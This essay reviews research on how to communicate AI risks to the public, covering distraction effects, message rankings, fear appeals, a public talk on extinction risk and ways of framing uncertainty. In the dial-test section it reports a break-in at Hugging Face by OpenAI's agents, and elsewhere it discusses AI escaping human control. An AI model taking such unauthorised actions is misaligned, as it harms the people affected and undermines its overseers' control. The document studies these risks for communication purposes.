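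In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial to dispute it, and reports that they also called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, gives a more practical reason for starting with present risks. She says in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry AI activists rethink their strategy* that efforts to change government policy will fail unless people build power from below, so AI has to resonate "as an issue that is affecting people's material lives".

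Someone who sees a serious chance of extinction can reply that an audience told only about jobs won't know what the speaker fears most, and may feel misled on finding out. No experiment can settle this question of honesty, but researchers can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and which subjects make them want to act.

### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

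*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of existential risk is a distraction into steps. Such talk supposedly has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, which then draw attention away from real harms. Each step can fail. Investment in AI did grow, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. The paper accepts that a warning can distract people if it is very abstract, covers only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms, all of which a speaker can easily avoid.

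Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

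In each experiment, a control group read nothing, while everyone else read five headlines with their opening text. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's about immediate risks, and another's about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style or political slant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three ratings.

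The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The usual threshold is 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
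| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

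People who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is a small change, but they had read only five headlines. Their ratings of immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is what the distraction argument predicts, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't repeat it. Its published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so if headlines like these do distract readers, they don't distract them much.

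In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because extinction would presumably do far more harm than job loss. Perhaps their impact ratings partly reflected how real each outcome seemed. The ratings for the two kinds of risk differed mostly on whether the harm would happen. Similarly, the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed far more about causes and forecasts than about values.

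Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. It might still do so inside institutions, because a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon has to choose its witnesses, while a reader can worry about both kinds of risk at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The experiments should therefore reassure someone addressing a public meeting more than someone advising a government on what to fund.

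### What people say would move them

Even if talk of extinction does not harm other causes, it may do little to win support for preventing extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

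The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times. Messages that people often pick as most compelling score high, and those they pick as most and least compelling about equally often score around zero. People who rate messages one by one tend to give everything a high mark, and MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose.

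Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A theme's score also depended on how well the researchers had written its three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme averaged about zero. An unlucky choice of words could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

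MaxDiff only ranks themes against each other, so it can't show whether any message works. Jobs could come top and extinction last whether all six themes would lead people to contact their representatives or none would. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts some doubt on the ranking of jobs as the most mobilising theme.

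The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations involved in AI advocacy, and they say openly that they want to build public pressure for regulation. A clear winner would help them do that more than a mixed result would. But they also take extinction seriously, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to lose, so the result is somewhat more believable.

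### Two audiences to start with

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend whom to approach first, based on a June 2025 survey by Seismic of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed their views between fifteen pairs of opposing statements, and a statistical procedure sorted the respondents into twenty segments. Two segments looked especially promising because their members vote, take part in civic action and worry about what AI will do.

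One of these segments, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, contains an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. Most have mid-level office jobs, often technical ones. They use AI avidly and would trust it with their finances more readily than most people, yet they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that it could soon do almost everything in their job. The 31.2 million World Guardians are more affluent and slightly older. They feel that their jobs are fairly safe and worry more about future generations, the climate and AI making decisions in war. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

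A talk about losing one's job would suit the Urbanites, but the Guardians might wonder why it left out larger risks. This is an inference from what each segment worries about. The segments come from the June survey and the message rankings from a separate survey in October, so the rankings don't show which messages either segment prefers.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails to engage people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has experienced anything like extinction.

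Research on other subjects supports all of these tendencies, but the authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in communication about AI. They tested which messages people chose, and their explanation of those choices is an interpretation.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the paper's own evidence poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better. According to the paper, the story that gripped the public most was the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, which led to a lawsuit. When the news broke in August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose sharply, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. People who avoid any thought of death would be unlikely to search for news about a suicide.

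The explanation based on exponential growth can apply only to warnings that rely on rapid self-improvement. The one based on personal relevance fits more of the evidence, including an apparent counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy although no full nuclear war had ever happened. The paper's reply is that millions of viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This may well be right, but it defends the explanation based on personal relevance in a way that weakens the one based on fear of death.

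A plainer possibility is that people prefer to act on dangers they believe in. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential harm less likely than immediate harm, and someone who thinks so has a perfectly good reason to sign the petition about jobs. If that explains the ranking, what the audience needs is a better account of how the harm could happen. (How frightening to make that account is a separate choice.)

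Another study suggests that future dangers can be persuasive too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes research on stories about people harmed by AI. Most of the stories came from news reports, but the most compelling was invented and set in the future, and it described an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. This is only one story, and a single victim is much easier to picture than the end of humanity. Still, audiences may be put off more by how abstract most extinction messages are than by the fact that they concern the future.

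### A British test with a different winner

Jobs may not be the best subject everywhere. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, reports on a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran the trial to measure how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

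Environmental harm wasn't among the six themes in the American test, so the two results are compatible. In both, jobs did much better than extinction. But Americans who chose jobs might have chosen differently if the environment had been listed, so a speaker shouldn't assume that jobs always come first. Social Change Lab has a stake in the subject too. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's director sought funding for the research by promising evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

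The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI campaigns on extinction, and its protest drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, while the petition collected over 1,800 signatures. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day, and the townspeople knew what they were trying to stop and who could stop it. The difference in turnout may be evidence for campaigning on local, winnable causes as much as evidence against talking about extinction.

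### From today's harms to tomorrow's

A speaker who wants to cover both kinds of risk could start with the familiar ones and work towards the strange ones. The research firm Engagious tried this in dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, each person listens to a script and turns a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The researchers record the settings second by second, so they can see how people reacted to each sentence.

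Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order that, it reports, worked with all four kinds of group:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
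4. Government action, including federal tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

In the July round, the script supported its claims about future dangers by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August more was known about the Hugging Face break-in, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

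The new script also differed by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction and by replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. So Engagious can't attribute the improvement to Hugging Face alone. Engagious also doesn't describe any group that heard about future dangers first. The order may be good, but the tests don't show that it is better than any other.

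The summary doesn't name a sponsor or report group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was or whether a sponsor had an interest in finding one. A listener who turns up the dial also approves of a sentence only at that moment, and may not still believe it later.

A real incident also supports less than it may seem to. The break-in shows that agents can do serious things nobody told them to do, but not that a future system could take over or would try to. A speaker who uses the Hugging Face break-in to make extinction seem plausible should explain the steps from one to the other, because a horrified audience is unlikely to notice if they are missing.

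### Bringing a distant risk into someone's own day

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a way to make unfamiliar risks feel more personal. They built a system of AI agents that asks people about their circumstances and helps them write a story about their own life in a possible future. The system proposes an opening and works out the consequences for that person. As they write, it suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

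They tested it on science funding with 1,007 people and on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In the first experiment, participants wrote for roughly six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

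The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 64% of the comparison group. The effect on policy support was less consistent. Compared with the expert's story, support rose by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, where there was also no clear effect compared with irrelevant writing. Making a risk feel closer therefore doesn't guarantee that people will support doing something about it.

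The satellite experiment is the better test of personalisation because the expert's story also described an attack. In the science funding experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. People who wrote about a loss may have reacted differently from people who read about a success, whoever the main character was. Ashkinaze and colleagues also used different policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the larger effect.

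Neither subject was AI risk. People can imagine living through a day when satellites fail, but after extinction they would have no day to write about. The method seems better suited to the earlier stages of losing control, such as AI agents disabling a hospital's records. A speaker can use the idea without any software by asking listeners what they would do if their bank's systems stopped working one morning. But a story can make an improbable risk feel as close as a probable one, so the speaker still has to say how likely the event is.

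### How the results fit together

A bookkeeper could take part in all these studies and respond differently in each without contradicting herself. After reading five headlines about extinction, she raises her rating of AI's capability to cause it from 2 to 3 out of 5, but is no less worried about bias or fraud. Asked to choose between messages, she picks the one about jobs because her own is at risk. Listening to a script, she turns up her dial at the mention of children and again at the account of Hugging Face. A story about her own town without satellites makes that danger feel close.

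Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed about risks, Trippenbach and colleagues measured preferences between messages, and Engagious measured momentary approval. A message can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so someone who says that research has shown extinction talk "works" or "doesn't work" needs to say which measure they mean.

None of the studies measured how serious the risks are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that concerned them most over the years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts were far from agreeing. Job loss wasn't among the top five. A speaker can begin with jobs because the audience cares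 about them, but shouldn't suggest that job loss is what experts fear most.

Cyberattacks, the experts' first choice, also fall between the two sides of the dispute. A cyberattack can be a present harm or a catastrophe, depending on its scale, and people can take it seriously without believing in a machine with its own plans. Many audiences would probably find it easier to move on to larger dangers from cyberattacks than from redundancy payments.

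### Popular policies that may miss the danger

The main objection to leading with jobs is that it may succeed and still do nothing to prevent loss of control. People who are afraid of unemployment will reasonably ask for retraining, better benefits or a tax on robots. A government could grant all of these while companies kept building systems they can't control. When Battiston and colleagues asked people in three countries which policies they wanted in response to AI and automation, most of the options were of this kind, including a universal income, lower taxes on labour and more education. Of the policy groups they describe, only constraints on big technology companies come close to dealing with dangerous models.

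Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign about present harms could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age limits on chatbots. They reply that tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection could all begin as responses to a child's death and later help to prevent a catastrophe. They point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security were separate issues until campaigners grouped them as "the environment".

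*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example. A coroner attributed Molly Russell's death partly to the negative effects of online content, and attention turned from harmful posts to platform design. The Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than the harms involved in her death, and ministers have kept extending it. The essay says nobody has shown that the same would happen with the most advanced AI, and calls this the claim "most worth testing". Looking only at successful laws also doesn't show how many campaigns ended with a narrow fix and a satisfied public.

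The reply is more convincing for harm to children than for job loss. If a chatbot harms a child, the obvious remedy is to make the company test its product, and similar tests could detect other dangers. If AI takes someone's job, the product may be working exactly as intended, and a safety test won't bring the job back. So job loss, which came first in the American ranking, may be a worse route than child safety to rules about loss of control.

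New supporters who join over present harms may also refuse to take up extinction risk. One reader replied to the essay that extinction risk was "massively overblown", but offered to join a movement against the harms that are plainly visible now. That reader could be a valuable ally on children's chatbots and still oppose a slowdown meant to prevent extinction. A campaign that assumes such people will eventually change their minds will probably lose them.

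There may be less need to convert anyone. In the July tests, Engagious found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker can therefore ask for the policy openly and give each listener a reason that is true. At a meeting of parents, for example, it could sound like this:

> "In this country, a company doesn't need an independent safety test to release a chatbot that children confide in, or to release a much more powerful system. I'm worried about both, and the second could be far worse. A law requiring independent tests before release would cover both, and you can support it even if you think I'm wrong about the second."

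At a meeting about jobs, the speaker would need to admit that there are two requests, one to help people who lose their work and another to control dangerous systems.

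## Choosing how alarming to be

After choosing which risks to cover, speakers must decide how frightening to make them sound. One speaker might say that a cyberattack could disable a hospital, while another might describe the patients who would die and their ages. Both accounts could be accurate. Public health campaigners have faced this choice for decades with smoking, dangerous driving and AIDS, and most research on fear appeals comes from work like theirs.

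### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, developed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. Its main idea is that frightened people can try to control either the danger or their own fear. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, described what happens when someone hears a warning:

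1. They judge the threat, meaning how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they judge the recommended response. They ask whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If they believe both, they act against the danger. Someone afraid of skin cancer buys sunscreen.
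4. If they doubt either, they manage their fear instead. They avoid thinking about cancer, deny that they are at risk, or turn against whoever warned them.

So the threat determines how strongly people react, and efficacy determines what kind of reaction they have. Witte gives the example of radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they didn't think their own homes were at risk. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities made the opposite mistake by reassuring people about the threat without telling them what to do. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

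Witte also predicts that if a speaker keeps making a threat sound worse without making the remedy sound better, people will reach a critical point where they stop trying to prevent the threat and start managing their fear. To find out who has passed this point, she subtracts a person's perceived threat from their perceived efficacy. In her example, someone who scores 22 out of 28 for threat and 7 for efficacy gets −15, so she would expect them to be managing their fear. Someone with the same threat score and 23 for efficacy gets +1, so she would expect them to be trying to prevent the threat.

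In her studies, though, Witte first standardised the scores, measuring each person against the group's average. The differences then always average zero, so about half of any audience will usually come out negative, however hopeful or desperate it is as a whole. In her two pilot studies, on AIDS messages, students split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. The formula can show which listeners feel more helpless than others, but not whether a whole room has passed the critical point. Witte called these results preliminary.

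The model also needs adjusting before anyone applies it to AI. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of coping with fear. That may be right for some protesters, but no individual precaution, like wearing sunscreen, protects against a reactor accident or a dangerous AI system. When only a company or a government can remove the danger, putting pressure on them may be the most sensible way to control the danger.

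### What happened in 248 comparisons

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. The researchers averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and expressed them in standard deviations.

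| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message included none | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Message recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Message recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| University students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| General public | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
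| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

The overall effect would move an average person above about 61% of the comparison group. Messages had about twice the effect when they told people that they could act or that acting would help. Messages without such a statement still worked on average, so the meta-analysis contradicts the strict prediction that fear backfires when the speaker offers no remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also tested three predictions about reminders of death, which some researchers blame for the weak results of extinction messages, and the evidence supported none of them.

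The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is weaker evidence than the overall result, because it mostly compares separate studies that also differed in other ways. A few researchers varied efficacy within one study. In a 1966 study by Chu, the effect of fear rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 1.71 as efficacy went from low to medium to high. But in a much smaller study by Wurtele and Maddux, fear had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 when the message told people only that they were able to act.

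There is also reason to doubt that frightening people without offering a remedy would be equally harmless with AI. A smoker who reads about lung cancer already knows he could stop smoking, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Someone who hears that AI might end humanity probably has no such remedy in mind.

The last row of the table matters most to a speaker deciding how alarming to be. People who saw the most frightening messages were no more persuaded than people who saw moderately frightening ones. Only 21 samples allowed this comparison and the interval is wide, so extra fear might help or hurt somewhat, but there is no good evidence that a speaker gains anything by making a serious message terrifying.

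Changing behaviour is harder than changing attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination rates. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against using fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

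### Gloom about the climate

Fear appeals about health mostly ask people to protect themselves. Climate change is a closer comparison to AI, because one person's efforts make little difference to either. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries.

Arousing negative emotion increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention tested. Other interventions did the most to change beliefs and policy support, but their effects were small. Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support by 2.6%. No intervention increased participation in a tree-planting scheme, which took more effort, and several reduced it. Gloomy messages also lowered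 policy support among climate sceptics, according to a university press release, *Psychology study unearths ways* (2024). A campaigner who judged a gloomy message by how widely people shared it could therefore miss that it was losing support among sceptics.

These results may not carry over to AI. People have heard about climate change for decades, many have firm views on it, and the effects depended on what they believed beforehand. They can also see floods and droughts for themselves, while nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control. But the best tone for talking about AI probably also depends on what the speaker wants listeners to do, because the same thing happened in an experiment on AI.

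### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles on AI risk or no article. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or because they got out of control. One article described only the risks, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

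The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. It increased the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. The mixed article had the second-largest effect, followed by the hopeful article. The frightening article would have had an even larger effect if readers hadn't found it less credible.

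The results on policy were different. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the three groups didn't differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article were also more likely to think regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks.

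This is the most relevant experiment on how alarming to be about AI, but Johanna cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so, as one reader pointed out, another difference between the articles could explain the results. The hopeful article was more cheerful, but it also described efforts to reduce the risk. Its readers may have supported regulation because they had learned that something could be done, as Witte's model would predict.

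Another team surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, using longer articles about everyday harms or benefits. One group read an article of about 400 words on how AI could damage jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another group read a similar article on how AI could improve them, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the harms article shifted people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points for the worse, and the benefits article shifted them 0.40 points for the better. The harms article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered support for developing AI by 0.67. The benefits article did not reduce support for regulation.

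People who read about harms also became less confident that science solves problems, by 0.22 points. That could be a drawback for a speaker who wants the audience to trust safety researchers. But the study's researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article, so no one in it could be removed for skimming. If the people removed cared less about AI than the rest, the groups were no longer comparable, which may explain some of the effects.

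In an older experiment, a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers made little difference to people's support for it. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Some read a "social progress" frame, which said that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that AI brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 in the first group and 2.41 in the second, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. People who read no frame averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group.

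Pictures of the Terminator and other menacing film robots had no clear effect on support for AI by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the pictures together with the Pandora's box sentence. Bingaman and colleagues didn't measure fear of AI or willingness to act, so their result can't show whether the pictures would help a campaign.

### An evening at Harvard

Reading an article alone is very different from spending an hour with a speaker who thinks everyone may die. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing may understand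 human values better. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after the event to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

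That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are ranked, so it can jump 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up a range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

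The same people answered both times, so the rise can't come from comparing different audiences, and it was too large to be chance. The study is good evidence that a blunt warning, followed by a real discussion, doesn't have to make interested listeners dismiss the danger. Agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority also rose slightly, from 93% to 96%.

The result is much weaker evidence about people who would never go to such a talk. The audience had chosen an event with an extreme title, and their average estimate was already about 50%, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have walked out. The study had no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of Soares's warning from the effect of the discussion, or of answering the same question again after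 hearing which answer the speaker favoured. The speaker and the moderator also ran the study.

Newcomers seemed to change their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only afterwards, so someone who had just changed their mind might have decided they hadn't known much before.

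Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a bigger reaction, but his test was weaker. He had 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. He had no control group either, and because he asked people to judge the text's effect on them, they could easily guess the answer he hoped for.

### Pairing the threat with an action

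People who apply Witte's model usually advise pairing a threat with something listeners can do. For AI, the action should be real and proportionate. It is real if listeners can take it and it has some chance of reducing the danger. It is proportionate if it suits the size of the danger and the speaker doesn't exaggerate what it can achieve. If a speaker warns of extinction and then suggests changing a chatbot's privacy settings, the action is not proportionate, and listeners will conclude either that the danger can't be so bad or that nobody has a better idea.

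The meta-analysis supports pairing a threat with an action, and the higher support for regulation among readers of Johanna's hopeful article is weaker evidence for the same approach. But her results on a pause show how it can go wrong. If people hear that clever researchers are already reducing the danger, they may feel that they can leave it to them. The survey by Battiston and colleagues found a similar problem: statements that promised policies for workers could make people less willing to sign a petition. So a speaker should offer efficacy, by telling people what they could still do, and not just comfort. For instance, listeners may relax if they hear "researchers are working on safety tests", but they can learn what remains to be done from "researchers have developed safety tests, and no law here makes companies use them".

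The studies also can't show whether an action would work. A false promise that a petition will make AI safe might raise efficacy scores as much as a true one, at least until the petition fails. Speakers have to check this themselves before they recommend an action.

How much fear to add depends on how frightened the audience already is. People who think AI is harmless need to understand the threat first, or they'll have no reason to care about a remedy. For people who are already frightened and feel helpless, Witte recommends concentrating on the remedy. Asking the audience before the talk whether anyone could make AI slow down should help a speaker tell these groups apart. In a mixed room, it is probably best to state the danger clearly once and spend most of the time on how it could happen and who could prevent it.

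A speaker who believes extinction is a serious possibility should say so, even to people who might find it upsetting, but can do it in a calm sentence, without describing how everyone's children would die.

### When one person can do very little

Most listeners can't reduce the danger from advanced AI much by themselves. If a retired teacher stops using ChatGPT, OpenAI will train its next model anyway. She knows how to write to her representative, so she doesn't lack self-efficacy, but she doubts, with good reason, that the letter would change anything.

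Vlasceanu advises bringing up the "usefulness and efficacy of engaging in collective action" with people who are uncertain about climate change, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). This is sensible advice for AI too, but only if the speaker can say which collective action is useful. We know much more about the effects of some actions than others.

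| Action | What is known | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | Many people will sign, but the petition against Eric Schmidt did not keep him from speaking | Whether a petition would change AI policy |
| Joining a mass protest | Large anti-nuclear movements came before treaties in 1963 and 1987, but did not prevent the arms race | How much the protests contributed to the treaties |
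| Campaigning for a particular law | Laws can change what AI companies do, as European privacy law did with Meta | How much one campaign, or one supporter, adds to the chance of passing a law |
| Pressing an employer, school or council | Someone nearby can make the decision alone | Whether it would have any effect on the most powerful AI systems |

People who want to build a movement tend to be more confident that public pressure works. Wilson argues that it led to the nuclear treaties, and that climate activism by groups such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion led to the Paris Agreement of 2015, but both groups began in 2018. Pressure from other campaigners may well have helped, but the fact that these treaties followed protests doesn't show that the protests caused them.

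Campaigning for a particular law seems to suit a large danger best, because a law can bind companies whose managers don't want to slow down. Pressing a school or an employer is more likely to succeed but achieves less. Someone worried about how her son's school uses chatbots should start with the school, but it would be wrong to tell her that this protects humanity from superintelligence.

A speaker can be honest about the odds and still ask for help. They might say, "Your letter won't make AI safe by itself. If enough people write about this bill, their letters might affect how our representative votes, but I can't promise even that." This may persuade fewer people to write than telling them they can save the world, but those who do write won't feel cheated if the bill fails.

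People are entitled to hear about a serious danger even when the speaker knows of no action worth recommending, just as a doctor tells patients about an illness that has no cure yet. In that case, the speaker should say so plainly, keep the frightening detail to a minimum, and explain what would have to change before listeners could help.

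## Stating uncertainty and the record of past alarms

A speaker who says calmly that AI could wipe out humanity will soon be asked how likely that is and when it might happen. Nobody knows, and the experts who have tried to work it out disagree by decades about the timing. Giving a single number hides this disagreement, while saying only that experts disagree is accurate but doesn't help an audience much.

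### Four separate uncertainties

People who disagree about AI risk may disagree about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, whether people can keep it under control, or how much harm it would do if they couldn't. An overall probability mixes these together. Suppose that Ann and Bashir both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%:

| | Ann | Bashir |
|---|---|---|
| AI powerful enough to cause it exists by 2050 | 80% | 20% |
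| If so, people lose control of it | 25% | 50% |
| If they do, catastrophe follows | 50% | 100% |
| Overall | 10% | 10% |

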